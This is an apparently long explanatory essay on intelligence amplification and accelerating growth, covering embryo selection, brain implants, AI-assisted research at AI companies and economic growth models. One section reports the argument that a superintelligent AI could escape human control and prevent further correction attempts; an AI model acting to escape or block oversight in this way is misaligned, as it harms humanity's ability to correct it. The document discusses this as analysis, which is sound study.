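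A week before the announcement, the advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Selection could produce an average gain of 7 points and still usually miss the smartest embryo. In the 28 families, the height score explained about 24% of the variation in height, somewhat more than Nucleus claims for intelligence, but it identified the tallest child only a quarter of the time.

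Professional bodies object to any clinical use of polygenic embryo screening. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, called it a "nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not yet use. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had taken a similar position in 2024. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence comes from models rather than children. The first baby whose parents used polygenic scores to select an embryo was born in 2020, so nobody can yet compare the prediction for an embryo with the adult it became.

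American federal law leaves parents free to choose embryos by their genetic scores. In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for conditions that the regulator has approved, and low intelligence is not one of them.

### Editing embryos

Parents who select among embryos are limited to the genes they pass on, but a geneticist could in principle edit an embryo to carry variants that neither parent has. *Embryo Editing* adds that a clinic could edit a single embryo instead of scoring many, and that if this embryo failed to implant, the next could be given the same edits, whereas a couple relying on selection would have to settle for their second choice.

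Editing embryos requires more knowledge than selecting among them. Many of the genetic markers in a polygenic score predict intelligence only because people tend to inherit them along with another variant that affects it. Such a marker can help parents choose between embryos, but editing it would not change their intelligence. Each variant that does affect intelligence also has a very small effect. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 10 points would take 50 edits, and any of them could damage the DNA elsewhere.

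In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. Since 2015 the US Congress has used the government's yearly budget to prevent the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In May 2025 three international and American organizations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium, but start-ups entered the field that year anyway. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could edit embryos safely, and Manhattan Genomics, in New York, has similar plans. Both say they want to prevent disease, but a method safe enough for dozens of edits could also be used for enhancement.

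### Many generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom thought the largest gains would come from repeated selection, which they called iterated embryo selection. Shulman had first described it in 2009. A laboratory would go through four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
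3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large, then transfer the final embryos to the womb.

Ten rounds would take about five years, while ten human generations take about 250. The total gain would be 115 points if every round added the full 11.5, or about 72 at the accuracy Nucleus claims. Bostrom used projections of this size in *Superintelligence*. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the book, he thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

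The real gain would be smaller than these estimates. Each round of selection uses up some of the genetic variation that the next round needs. Reshuffling the DNA also separates markers from the variants they stand for, so a score becomes less accurate with each round unless researchers update it. Updating it would be hard because the score is based on data from ordinary people, and the later embryos would have combinations of genes that nobody has ever had. An IQ of 172 or 215 also has little meaning, because almost nobody in a test's norm group scores that high.

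Breeders have moved farm animals far beyond the natural range of milk or egg production. A commenter under *Have people thought much about the social consequences of this?* warns against relying too much on this comparison when thinking about intelligence. Enormous milk production was never useful in the wild, so natural selection had left easy gains for breeders. Natural selection had probably already produced more of the easy gains in intelligence, much as Yudkowsky's Algernon's Law implies. The commenter allows for exceptions where old constraints no longer apply.

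Nobody can carry out the procedure in humans, because human stem cells can't be reliably turned into working eggs and sperm. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes that a laboratory would have to take many cells through every stage of development and fertilization in every generation, and that no trend in stem-cell research shows when this will be possible. *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such laboratory-grown cells. Even then, researchers would have to show that a child born after ten rounds of selection is healthy, despite any errors that accumulate over those rounds.

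Parents might also not want the result. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need many donors, and the final child would be only distantly related to any one of them. Crossing the final embryos with the parents' own cells would restore the relationship but undo much of the gain. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom replied that approval of IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that opinion changed quickly afterwards.

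### How soon gains could feed back

Ordinary embryo selection is too slow to cause a takeoff. If every couple in the world used IVF and each 25-year generation gained 7 IQ points, the average would rise by 2.8 points a decade, about as fast as scores were already rising in the trend Chalmers extrapolated. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that IVF is so burdensome that probably no more than about a tenth of Americans would ever have children this way.

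A small rise in average IQ can still greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. On the usual bell curve, about 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average rose by 7 points, about 1 in 177 would. If a tenth of children gained 7 points and the rest gained nothing, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 32%. This might noticeably increase the supply of scientists, but only after those children had grown up.

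Genetic enhancement could create a feedback loop, because more intelligent geneticists could develop better polygenic scores and so help parents have even more intelligent children. But with ten embryos to choose from, even a perfect score would yield only about 1.6 times the gain that Nucleus claims today. Larger gains would require more embryos, more rounds of selection, or many safe genetic edits.

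Repeated selection shortens the genetic part of the cycle to a few years, but it doesn't shorten childhood. All ten rounds would use methods developed by ordinary scientists, and the enhanced people wouldn't contribute to the acceleration until about 25 years later. Ability would make one very large jump, followed by a long wait before the next. In the growth equation, I would rise steeply once, and k would matter only for what the enhanced scientists did as adults.

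### Halting AI and enhancing people first

Enhancement appeals to people who fear superintelligent machines partly because it is slow. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, people will lose control of it. They want governments to stop its development everywhere and favour using the time to make people more intelligent. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. MIRI's *New Paper* had already said in 2013 that repeated embryo selection mattered for the strategy of making AI safe.

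The argument starts from the alignment problem, which is how to give a superintelligent machine aims that people can live with. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers are far from solving it and may get only one attempt, because a machine that escaped control would prevent another. People much more capable than anyone alive would be more likely to find a solution and to notice when a promising one is wrong. Chalmers's point that minds based on human ones would keep roughly human values also applies to these enhanced people.

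Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement, asks in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) whether enhancement would raise or lower the risk that AI destroys humanity. He thinks it would lower the risk, but he asks for counterarguments and says he could possibly talk himself out of the work. His earlier survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, covers ways to produce many people who are very good at solving difficult problems. It opens with a table comparing the methods, but he stresses that he made up the numbers.

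The proposal needs much larger gains than companies now claim to sell. On the usual bell curve, about 11 million people alive today have an IQ above 145, and hardly any of them work on alignment. If people of that ability could solve the problem, recruiting and training a few thousand of them would be much quicker than raising a new generation. Waiting for enhanced children makes sense only if the problem is too hard for anyone alive and enhancement can go well beyond the present human range. Going that far would take repeated selection, extensive editing or another technique that doesn't exist yet.

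Enhancing embryos would also take decades to produce researchers. Even a child conceived in 2027 would not be doing research before about 2052. If laboratories completed ten rounds of selection by 2045, the first resulting children would start their careers around 2070. Treating adults would be quicker, but it would require reaching billions of cells in a developed brain, while editing an embryo requires changing only one cell or a few.

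Critics doubt that a halt could last that long. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every two years, it would grow about four million times in 44 years, and a training run that now costs $1 billion would cost about $240. Governments would therefore have to restrict chip-making and research on algorithms as well as large data centres, and keep doing so through many changes of leadership. Rival states might also suspect each other of cheating. Supporters can reply that the difficulty of a halt doesn't make superintelligence any safer. They can also argue that enhancement is worth speeding up even without a halt. If superintelligence is 40 or 50 years away, getting more capable researchers ten years sooner could still help.

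More intelligent people would not necessarily be wiser. Many of the people building the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear are already exceptionally intelligent. If enhancement improved people's ability to build powerful AI as much as their ability to make it safe, the dangerous work would speed up too, and the race might end the same way but sooner. A halt would reduce this problem by forbidding the dangerous work, so the proposal would still depend on the halt after the enhanced people had grown up. Parents can't select for wisdom directly, because researchers would first need a test of wisdom and results from hundreds of thousands of people to build a genetic score for it.

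Enhancement could also widen inequality. Richer parents can more easily pay for IVF and scoring, and the scores work best for people of European ancestry, so the first gains would mostly go to families that already have advantages. Live Science raises the prospect of a society of genetic haves and have-nots. Public funding, which some countries already provide for IVF, could spread the benefits of ordinary embryo selection. It would help less with the proposal to enhance people before building superintelligence. That proposal could start with a few thousand children, and everyone else would have to trust them with a decision about the future of humanity. The children would also bear the medical risks of an untried method.

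## Human-machine teams and proposals to merge with computers

Adults can't benefit from choosing an embryo's genes, but they can work with computers, as Licklider and Engelbart wanted. Chess gave an early measure of how much this helps. In 1993 Vinge called for tournaments open to teams of a person and a program, and the first such match took place in 1998.

### Chess with a computer at hand

In June 1998 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both players using computer assistance. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used the program Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0. They tied 3–3, and Kasparov won the playoff. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, and he later explained that the computers had cancelled his advantage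 in calculation. The Independent called the match futile and described the five-minute playoff as the only decent chess, played when neither man had time to use his laptop.

"Freestyle" tournaments could test whether a human-machine team beats a program, which a match between two teams can't, because they let people enter with any help they liked and also let programs play alone. In June 2005, with four players left in the first of a series of these tournaments, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) announced that two amateurs using three computers had beaten the grandmasters' teams. The amateurs were Steven Cramton, rated 1685, and Zackary Stephen, rated 1398. Alone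 against a grandmaster rated 2500, Cramton would expect to score about one point in 110 games.

The tournament also went badly for Hydra, one of the strongest programs, which ran on special hardware but missed the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* reported. *The Year 2005 in Review* records that in the same month Hydra beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, with five wins and a draw. But eight rounds of freestyle play are a small sample, and a team in the United Arab Emirates used Hydra to win the second tournament. Kasparov concluded from Cramton and Stephen's success that weak players with a good process could beat strong players with a worse one. Engelbart would have credited their methodology and training.

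The best evidence that people contributed something comes from the sixth tournament, in 2007, because the machine playing alone had better hardware. The program Rybka, running alone on 32 processors, came first in the qualifying stage (Arno Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). But the team of Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, won the final, and three other human-computer teams finished half a point behind. In *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel credits the teams' well-prepared openings, for which people had studied in advance where the program would go wrong.

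That kind of help becomes less useful as programs improve. Suppose a player overrules the program ten times in a match, and each good decision gains as much as a bad one loses. A player who is right six times gains two overall. If the program improves until the player is right only once, the player loses eight overall and would do better never to overrule the program. Something like this has probably happened. In correspondence chess, whose players may consult programs and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. People may still contribute a little that the results don't reveal, because no contribution can improve on perfect play, but evidence of this is hard to find. If they no longer contribute, the period in which a person and a program together beat the program alone lasted perhaps fifteen years. Licklider had expected a similar interim for thinking in general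 but was unsure how long it would last.

### Kurzweil's trend and his feedback

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks people can avoid becoming spectators by joining their brains to machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Kurzweil arrived at the 2045 date by plotting how much computing a given sum of money had bought since about 1900, from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to microchips, and extending the curve. He estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion brains would perform 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent $1 trillion a year on computers, it would add capacity for 10³⁵ calculations a second each year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

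Kurzweil's predicted date depends much more on how fast computers improve than on his estimate of the brain's computing power. If a brain performs a thousand times more calculations than he thought, computers that double in power every year need only ten more years to match it. A $1,000 computer in 2005 performed very roughly 10¹⁰ calculations a second, so reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would take about 53 doublings, or one every nine months. At one doubling every two years, which is closer to the recent pace, it would take until about 2111. Because the calculation covers only hardware, it gives a date for superintelligence only on the assumption that people will know how to turn calculations into thought. Thorstad's objection to treating transistors as a measure of intelligence therefore applies to it directly.

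None of this requires minds to improve minds. Kurzweil makes an argument of that type in an appendix to the 2005 book, but it is much more modest than his reputation suggests. He assumed that computing power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions give k = 1 in the growth equation, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the rate of growth itself rise. The result is faster than any ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time, and the extra acceleration comes from the spending. Someone could accept the model without believing that a more intelligent designer makes any difference.

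Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and link the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers elsewhere. Nobody has yet put such a robot in a human brain. If the link did work, the biological part would not stay important for long by his own measure. If the added computer began with the same capacity as the brain and doubled every year, the brain would supply less than a thousandth of the total after ten years. Kurzweil regards the result as an expanded person, but one could equally well describe it as an AI with a person attached. Brin's "neo-neocortex" had already raised this problem for Vinge.

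### What brain implants do in 2026

Existing brain-computer interfaces are medical devices for people who can't move or speak. Electrodes record the activity of neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement. The patient tries to move a hand or say a word, and a program learns which pattern of activity goes with which attempt. The program can then move a cursor or produce the word.

Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted its first device, with 1,024 electrodes, in a paralysed man in January 2024, and two years later it reported having 21 people in its trials. Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing a small mesh of electrodes through a blood vessel, and had treated about ten people by 2025. Late that year, American regulators allowed Paradromics to begin a trial of a speech implant. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman helped to found, has the most transhumanist name and aims. It raised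 about $250 million in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI, to develop brain-computer links that use ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of electrodes in the brain tissue.

| Means of communication | Speed |
|---|---|
| Neuralink's first patient moving a cursor (2024) | 8 bits a second |
| Neuralink's engineers using a mouse | about 10 bits a second |
| Speech implant, Stanford (2023) | 62 words a minute, about a quarter of them wrong |
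| Speech implant, University of California, Davis (2024) | about 32 words a minute, under 3% wrong |
| Ordinary conversation | about 160 words a minute |

An implant that comes close to the speed of a mouse is a very large gain for a man who can't move his hands, but a healthy person who had the surgery would control a computer more slowly than with a mouse. Faster implants will come, but it isn't clear that a healthy brain has much more to send. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people act and think at only about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion. A fast typist who produces ten characters a second is already close to that limit, since each character of English carries about 1 bit when a reader can use the earlier ones to predict it. If the estimate is right, the limit is inside the brain,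 and a faster connection to a computer won't raise it.

A device that took part in the brain's own processing would be more promising. The closest example is an experimental memory aid. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, when epilepsy patients remembered pictures correctly. When they later stimulated the same region with each patient's own successful patterns, the patients did about 35% better on the test. However, epilepsy often damages memory, and the task was simple. No trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person reason better, and each new version of an implant meant to raise intelligence would still need years of safety trials.

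### Programmers with AI tools

Most people who use AI to help them think do so through a keyboard, and programmers have used it most heavily. Programmers are also easy to study because their work leaves records. METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran one of the few randomized trials. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in early 2025 on software projects where they had worked for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

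The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects unusually well, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times makes it hard to trust anyone's own estimate of how much AI helps.

METR began a second study in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that ten developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and that the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they didn't want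 to risk having to do without AI. The new study also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably also discouraged participation.

A trial can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers submit only some of their tasks. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's work and 80% on the other half. The true saving is 45%, but if the developer submits only tasks from the first half, the trial will measure 10%. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

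Studies of activity find much larger increases. He and colleagues (July 2026) found that pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit for review) rose to 2.09 times their baseline per developer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Perhaps the extra code was less valuable, or testing and deciding what to release took as long as before. Either way, counting code exaggerates the gain, while a randomized trial probably understates it if the keenest users of AI avoid taking part.

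### The companies that build the tool with the tool

Engelbart's strategy was to augment the people who build the tools. AI companies are the closest test of this strategy today, since their researchers use AI systems to write and test the next ones. The feedback is also much more direct than it was in Engelbart's laboratory, because an AI system that writes better training code helps improve its successor.

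All the figures in the next table come from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times (April to June 2026) | over 45 times (July to September 2026) |
| Anthropic: research and development work that its AI, Claude, "leads" | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI: tasks of 2 to 4 hours that agents finish alone | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
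| OpenAI: tasks of 4 to 8 hours that agents finish alone | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

The first row is the most spectacular and probably the least informative. The two figures may not use the same method, but taken at face value they imply that each engineer became more than five times as productive in one summer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, says that even the eightfold figure is almost certainly an overstatement. The larger figure comes from the company's share prospectus, which also claims that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution and says that no third party has verified several of its internal measures.

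The other rows come closer to what matters but also have problems. Anthropic worked out the share of its AI R&D work that Claude leads from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and used its own models for the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. OpenAI's figures, from its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), are also estimates, and part of the rise may reflect what researchers chose to delegate. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

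In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Developers in METR's first trial thought they needed 80% of their usual time when using AI, but they needed 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about 2.7 times.

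OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its staff, researchers who would accept 60% of the staff with agents think that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If extra colleagues bring diminishing returns, the implied gain is smaller. These answers are also opinions, but it is harder to answer carelessly about losing 40% of one's colleagues than about how many times more productive agents make people.

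Even a real fourfold gain in desk work would speed up research only 1.6 times if half of each cycle is spent waiting for experiments to run. This is consistent with the most important of these findings, Anthropic's September 2026 report of no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. OpenAI wrote in the same month, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity. At Anthropic, human code review had already become a bottleneck because Claude wrote so much of the code.

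Measures of the finished models give a similar result. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports OpenAI's version of an index of AI capabilities that the research institute Epoch AI compiles. The best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 on Epoch's. The two series aren't strictly comparable, but even if the whole difference is real, it amounts to a speed-up of only about 17%. The use of agents grew far more over the same period. By October, the agents of a typical OpenAI researcher were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work every day, eleven times as much as in May.

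The gains may also take time to appear, since the models released in 2026 were largely designed with the weaker tools of a few months before. The old difficulty with Engelbart's laboratory also applies here, on a much larger scale. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, and its spending on computers grew too, so nobody can attribute all of its progress to the loop.

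The companies have reasons to describe the loop favourably. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* quotes a statement to investors in the prospectus that internal use of Claude is "continuously accelerating our pace of development". This is consistent with the September finding, since a gain of 20% a year is also an acceleration, but it gives a different impression. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan, and adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

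### When amplification becomes automation

In February 2025, Anthropic classified what people did with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that 57% was augmentation, in which Claude collaborates with a person, and 43% was automation, in which Claude does the task directly. By January 2026, according to Anthropic, augmentation still made up just over half of conversations in its app, but automation dominated where businesses had connected Claude to their own software. This classification works for single tasks, but it can't be used to decide how to describe a company in which agents do a thousand small tasks alone and people decide what the tasks are for.

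Chess suggests a better test: remove the person and see whether the results get worse. In chess in 2007, they did. By this test, the AI companies of 2026 are still amplifying people. Without human researchers, nobody would choose the projects, and Anthropic has found no area of its research in which Claude works fully autonomously. But many parts of the work are already automated. Agents do most of the monitoring of training runs, for example, and it would be odd to say that they amplify a person when nobody is present.

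Spending is another indication. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes tracking the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital rather than people. Anthropic's prospectus contains a rough version of this measure. Since April 2026, its staff's monthly use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded the monthly cost of employing them, excluding pay in shares. List prices overstate what the computing costs Anthropic, but the comparison would still have seemed absurd in 2024.

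People now mainly contribute judgment about what to try. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, its November successor, some researchers described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said his own idea only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) also reports that one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

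Anthropic has tried to measure this advantage. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

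By a rough estimate from the two figures, a researcher who always took the model's suggestion would come out ahead only if more than about two thirds of the decisions were of the first kind, and good researchers presumably do better than that. So a person who overrules the model still helps, as the teams of 2007 did. If the model's scores keep rising, overruling it will eventually do more harm than good, and the loop will no longer be amplifying anyone. Its pace would then depend on computing power and experiments, and so would whether the feedback was strong enough for runaway growth.

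Engelbart would also have worried about this, because he wanted people to become more capable along with their tools. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A company can produce more while its staff understand less of what it produces, which leaves them poorly placed to judge the work if that is still their role.

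## Economic models of explosive growth

Economists have derived runaway growth from two ordinary assumptions: more people have more ideas, and better ideas let more people live. Neither requires people or machines to become more intelligent. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model on these assumptions and compared it with estimates of world population over a million years.

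### More people, more ideas

Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use every invention. Kremer therefore assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population.

His other assumption goes back to Thomas Malthus. When farming improves, more children survive, until the land is so crowded that income per person falls back to its old level. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

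Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself. A world with twice as many people grows at twice the percentage rate, so it adds four times as many people a year:

dp/dt = constant × p²

This is the growth equation with k = 2 and the number of people, p, in place of intelligence. The table compares it with some of Kremer's figures. If the model were exact, the value in the last column would be the same in every row.

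| Year | Population | Yearly growth that followed | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4% |

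Kremer's model fits the population data well from 1700 to 1960 and poorly before that. The early estimates come from archaeology and could be badly wrong, though no plausible error would remove the overall acceleration. In one of Kremer's tests, population before 200 BC appeared to grow faster than the model allows, perhaps because people were still settling empty land.

Kremer's other test is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a trend over time. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. The larger regions had more people and so should have made faster progress. By 1500 the four regions ranked in technology exactly as they did in land area, which would have had a 1 in 24 chance of happening if size didn't matter. The Tasmanians had even lost the ability to make bone tools. But four regions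 is a very small sample, and the Old World also had more plants and animals suited to farming. When Kremer fitted the model to the Old World's population density, it predicted less than a sixth of the density he reports for the Americas.

An equation of this type produced the 1960 projection that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date Kremer presumes was chosen in jest. Population growth instead peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. In Kremer's fuller model, growth slows because technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so income per person rises, and people with higher incomes have fewer children. A larger population still produced more ideas, but the extra output no longer increased the population. Income per person kept growing at a fairly steady rate.

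### A curve or a series of steps

Robin Hanson read the same history as a series of steps. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, sent to the extropians' mailing list in June 1998, Hanson (1998) wrote that the world economy had doubled every 15 years for about a century. He thought it might switch to doubling every month to four years within roughly the next 50 years. He based this forecast on the historical pattern, whereas his investment model of the same month started from the returns that investors require.

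*Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998) describes three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Growth within each mode is an ordinary exponential, with k = 1. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Another such step would bring the doubling time to about 55 days. Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" something of this kind within a century. The evidence is weak because three modes provide only two transitions.

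Hanson's series also overlaps with Kremer's, so a curve fitted to one does not independently confirm a curve fitted to the other. Hanson (2000) took his output figures from the economist Brad De Long, who used mostly the same population estimates as Kremer. For periods without output figures, De Long inferred output per person from population growth.

The choice between Kremer's and Hanson's accounts affects what to expect next. On Kremer's account, feedback caused the acceleration and its interruption caused the pause, so growth should accelerate again if something restores the feedback. Hanson gives no mechanism for his steps. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that if a new mode of growth emerged with industry, a still faster one might emerge later. That is possible, but the pattern doesn't show which invention would start it, so a great improvement in human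 intelligence might or might not do so.

### What better researchers add

Economists who study modern growth usually count researchers instead of the whole population. To see what enhancement would do, one can add the researchers' quality to an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in the 1990s:

dA/dt = c × (qL)^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and q is their average quality. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries mostly provide better tools and negative if they have mostly used up the easy ideas.

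If φ were above 1, technological progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of researchers. Kremer used the historical record to rule this out. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. With φ above 1, it should have risen by more than another 1.5 percentage points in the twentieth, to over 3.5%, but it did not.

With φ below 1, each percentage gain in technology becomes harder to achieve, so growth continues only if research effort keeps increasing. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, technology settles into growth at

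λn / (1 − φ)

The quality of researchers doesn't appear in this formula. A one-time rise in q therefore has a level effect, however large the rise.

Suppose technology grows by 1% a year and the number of researchers must grow by 3.1% a year to sustain this. A drug then doubles the quality of every researcher overnight. Growth jumps to 2%, but the researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and after 25 years growth is back to about 1.3%. In the long run it returns to 1%, with technology about 25% ahead of where it would have been. The gain is worthwhile, but it equals 22 years of ordinary progress and doesn't start a takeoff.

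### How strong the feedback has to be

Enhancement can do more than this if better technology keeps producing better researchers. Suppose that q rises as A^ψ, so that a 1% improvement in technology makes researchers ψ% better. The research equation becomes

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(λψ + φ)

With a fixed number of researchers, this is again the growth equation, with k = λψ + φ. Growth accelerates only if λψ + φ exceeds 1, or in other words if

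ψ > (1 − φ) / λ

Economists can estimate the right-hand side. When growth is steady, this side equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology. In the example, it was 3.1 divided by 1.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, measured how much more research effort progress now takes in various industries. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a figure from that work to put the threshold for the whole American economy at about 3.1. The threshold for computer chips is much lower. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers therefore doubled about four times while density doubled some 22 times, which gives a threshold of about 0.2.

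| | Whole American economy | Computer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for ψ | 3.1 | about 0.2 |
| Improvement in researchers needed with each doubling of technology | 8.6-fold | about 15% |
| Lasting gain in technology from doubling researchers' quality once | 25% | about 32-fold |

For human enhancement to cause explosive growth across the whole economy, researchers' output would have to double more than 3.1 times for each doubling of technology. At 1% a year, technology takes about 70 years to double, or nearly three human generations, so each generation of researchers would have to be about twice as productive as the last. If selection raised IQ by 7 points a generation, as Nucleus's claim implies, every 7 points would have to double a researcher's output. A scientist with an IQ of 142 would then discover four times as much as one with an IQ of 128, which seems too much to expect on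 average.

The chip figure looks far more encouraging, but it already includes the feedback from engineers using each generation of chips to design the next, so ψ must be additional to that feedback. The threshold also depends on the measure of progress. If useful computing power had grown at only half the percentage rate of density, the threshold would be about 0.4.

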